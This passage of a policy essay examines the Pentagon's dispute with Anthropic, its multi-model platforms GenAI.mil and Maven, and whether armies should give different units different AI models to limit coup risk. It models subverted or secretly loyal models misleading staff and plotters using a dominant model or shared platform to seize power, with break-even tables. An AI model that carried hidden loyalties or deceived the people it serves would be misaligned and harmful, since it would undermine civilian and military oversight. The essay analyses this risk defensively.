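Neither outcome of the case would force the Pentagon to buy Claude. The case matters more for how much the remaining suppliers can differ. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If companies expect punishment, they may all accept the same terms, and an army could have four suppliers whose models would all obey the same improper order. Michael replies that no single private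 company should set the rules for the armed forces. So far, the companies' terms still differ. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for a free hand, then added limits on surveillance after its staff and the public objected.

### More models, but one platform

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office platform, opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute kept Claude out. ChatGPT, which had gone through months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), arrived with Grok on 31 August 2026, almost nine months after the launch (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Gemini therefore had a long head start, and the platform had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost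 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Current usage figures for each model would be better evidence of convergence than the number of models on offer, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published them.

Michael now says that relying on one model was a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. He argues that the best model changes every month, or perhaps every week, so an army with only one could be stuck with a model that had fallen behind. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok much faster than either. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he has an interest in describing the change as an improvement.

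His point that the best model keeps changing weakens the argument for a single model. If the lead changes every few months and a full replacement takes seven months, a single-model force will often be running a model that is no longer the best. Some units in a mixed-model force may then have a better model than any unit in the single-model force.

Suppliers to the armed forces have also avoided relying on one developer. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin expected little disruption from the ban because no part of its work depended on a single vendor of language models, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic's removal also prompted generals and combatant commanders to call small defence AI companies, Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

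Toh and Mullins doubted in late October that the Pentagon's dependence on Claude had ended. They wrote that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that reports suggested it was relying more on OpenAI while still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The reports they link to for that struggle date from March, before most of the migration, so Michael's and Sankar's later accounts are more informative, though both men have an interest in the answer. But if the Pentagon now uses OpenAI's models for most of the work, it may have replaced one dominant supplier with another.

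Their broader argument is harder to answer. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the American armed forces and their allies. It holds the data the models use, so anyone who subverted it could mislead every model at once, whichever company had made them. Forethought's proposal for "balance of production" would protect against this only if it covered platforms like Maven as well as models and weapons.

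A shared platform also becomes more dangerous as fewer people work on each operation. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If he is right, far fewer people can notice false information from the platform or refuse to go on.

It is also hard to tell how much the choice of model matters for the work people do now. One American official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or read an inbox, so much of that gap would probably remain even if the platform added Claude. And if the Pentagon did replace Claude in Maven without any effect on operations, the leading models must be close substitutes for sorting and analysing intelligence. Giving different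 offices different models would then do little harm to the quality of their work, though it would still be unclear how well units using different models could fight together.

### A menu is not a mixed-model force

The Pentagon says it wants several models so that it can refuse a supplier's terms, use whichever model is best at the moment, and keep working if a supplier drops out. As with the drone wingmen's software, an army could do all this while running one model at a time. The Pentagon does not cite fear of a coup as a reason. Protection against a coup requires different units to run different models at the same time.

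Maven's users choose models when they build applications, and GenAI.mil's users choose from a menu. If one model is clearly better, nearly everyone could end up using it. A plotter who controlled a model could also help it spread, for example by making it faster or cheaper than the others. A state that wanted a mixed-model force would have to assign models to units and stop commanders from switching to a better one, and commanders would resent this in wartime.

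Using several models can also expose every unit to all of them. Suppose all headquarters use the same four models for different tasks, such as planning supplies and reading intelligence. If each model has an independent 5 per cent risk of being subverted, as in the earlier example, there is an 18.5 per cent chance that every headquarters relies on at least one subverted model, compared with 5 per cent if they all use a single model. If each headquarters uses only one of the four, split evenly, a subverted model reaches only a quarter of them. Staff who use several models may catch a subverted one by comparing answers, but only if they give the same question to more than one model.

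The Pentagon's choices fit Talmadge's claim about threats, because Michael defends the use of several models as a way to give soldiers better tools. If one developer gained a lasting lead, the Pentagon would have the same reason, effectiveness, to use that developer's model everywhere and keep the others in reserve.

### China and other countries

Much less is publicly known about other armed forces. Reuters reported in October 2025 that DeepSeek's models appeared in Chinese military tenders far more often than those of its rival Alibaba. This may be a sign of convergence, but tenders cover only part of what an army uses. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an army can run its own copies and the company cannot take them away. One of the Pentagon's reasons for wanting several suppliers therefore does not apply to an army that uses DeepSeek's models this way.

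Chinese models may also be less independent of American ones than they appear. C4ISRNET reported in July 2026 that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. Military models from different Chinese companies might therefore share an American model's mistakes or hidden tendencies.

Smaller countries may have only one leading developer at home. France, for example, has a defence agreement with Mistral. Such a country would need foreign models to build a mixed-model force, and another government might put pressure on their suppliers. Open-weight models would reduce the danger that a foreign supplier withdraws its product, but not the danger that the model has a hidden loyalty.

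### When mixing is worth its cost

Whether a state should assign different models to different units depends partly on how bad it thinks a seizure of power would be compared with a lost war. In an invented example, the chance that someone seizes power is 0.5 per cent a year with a single-model force, and mixing models cuts this to 0.2 per cent. The chance of a war is 4 per cent a year, and mixing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing it.

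Let *S* be the harm from a seizure of power and *D* the harm from a defeat. Each year, mixing prevents an expected harm of 0.003*S* and causes an expected harm of 0.04 × 0.05 × *D*, or 0.002*D*. It is worth doing if 0.003*S* is greater than 0.002*D*, which means a seizure of power must be more than two-thirds as bad as a defeat.

More generally, let *w* be the yearly chance of war, *d* the added chance of losing it, and *r* the reduction in the yearly chance of a seizure of power. Mixing pays if

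*S*/*D* > *wd*/*r*.

The table gives this break-even value of *S*/*D* for different levels of foreign threat, with *r* fixed at 0.3 percentage points. A force whose models are about equally good and communicate freely might face an added risk of 1 point, while one whose government also forbids contact between different models might face an added risk of 20 points.

| Yearly chance of war | Mixing adds 1 point to the chance of defeat | Mixing adds 5 points | Mixing adds 20 points |
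|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2% | 0.07 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4% | 0.13 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.67 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 3.33 | 13.33 |

A country with a 1 per cent yearly chance of war should accept a 5-point increase in its risk of defeat from mixing AI models, even if it thinks a seizure of power is only a fifth as bad as a defeat. If the yearly chance of war is 10 per cent, it should accept that increase only if it thinks a seizure is at least 1.67 times as bad as a defeat. But a state that can keep the increase to 1 point can justify mixing models even under a serious threat.

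The harm from mixing models depends on the enemy's strength as well as the chance of war. In McMahon and Slantchev's formula, an army of strength *s* beats an enemy of strength *T* with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). If mixing reduces the army's strength by a tenth, the chance of defeat rises by 1.7 percentage points against an enemy a quarter as strong, by 2.6 points against an equal one, and by 1.9 points against one three times as strong. Mixing therefore does the most harm when the two sides are evenly matched. Under this formula, if mixing raises the chance of defeat against an equal enemy by 5 points, it has reduced the army's strength by about 18 per cent.

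A weaker army may also invite attack. Suppose a single-model force would lose 30 per cent of its wars and a mixed-model force 35 per cent, and that mixing models raises the yearly chance of war from 4 to 4.4 per cent. The yearly chance of defeat then rises from 1.2 to 1.54 per cent, and the break-even value rises from 0.67 to 1.13. A small loss of deterrence can therefore matter almost as much as the loss of fighting power.

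The benefit of mixing depends on how independent the models are. In the earlier example with four developers, where a plotter needed half the force, mixing cut the risk by 72 per cent if the models failed independently and by 42 per cent if half of each model's risk came from a shared cause. With a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent and the original 4 per cent chance of war and 5-point loss, the break-even values are 0.56 and 0.95 respectively. If a quarter of the force were enough to seize power, mixing would raise the risk in both cases and not be worthwhile at any level of foreign threat.

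People will also disagree about how bad a seizure of power is compared with a military defeat. Those in a country that fights its wars far from home may think a seizure of power is many times worse, because their government and laws can survive a defeat. Those in a country whose neighbour wants to annex it could lose both in a defeat. A ruler who cares mainly about staying in power may accept more military weakness than his citizens would, because he can survive some defeats, as Saddam did in 1991, but not a successful coup.

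Once a war has begun, *w* is 100 per cent. If mixing models still adds 5 points to the chance of defeat and prevents a seizure of power in 0.3 per cent of years, a seizure would have to be almost 17 times as bad as a defeat to justify mixing during a year of war. A government might therefore plan to mix models in peacetime and switch every unit to the best one when war breaks out. But if the switch took as long as the Pentagon's replacement of Claude, the war might be over first. A plotter who controlled the chosen model would also gain control of the whole force.
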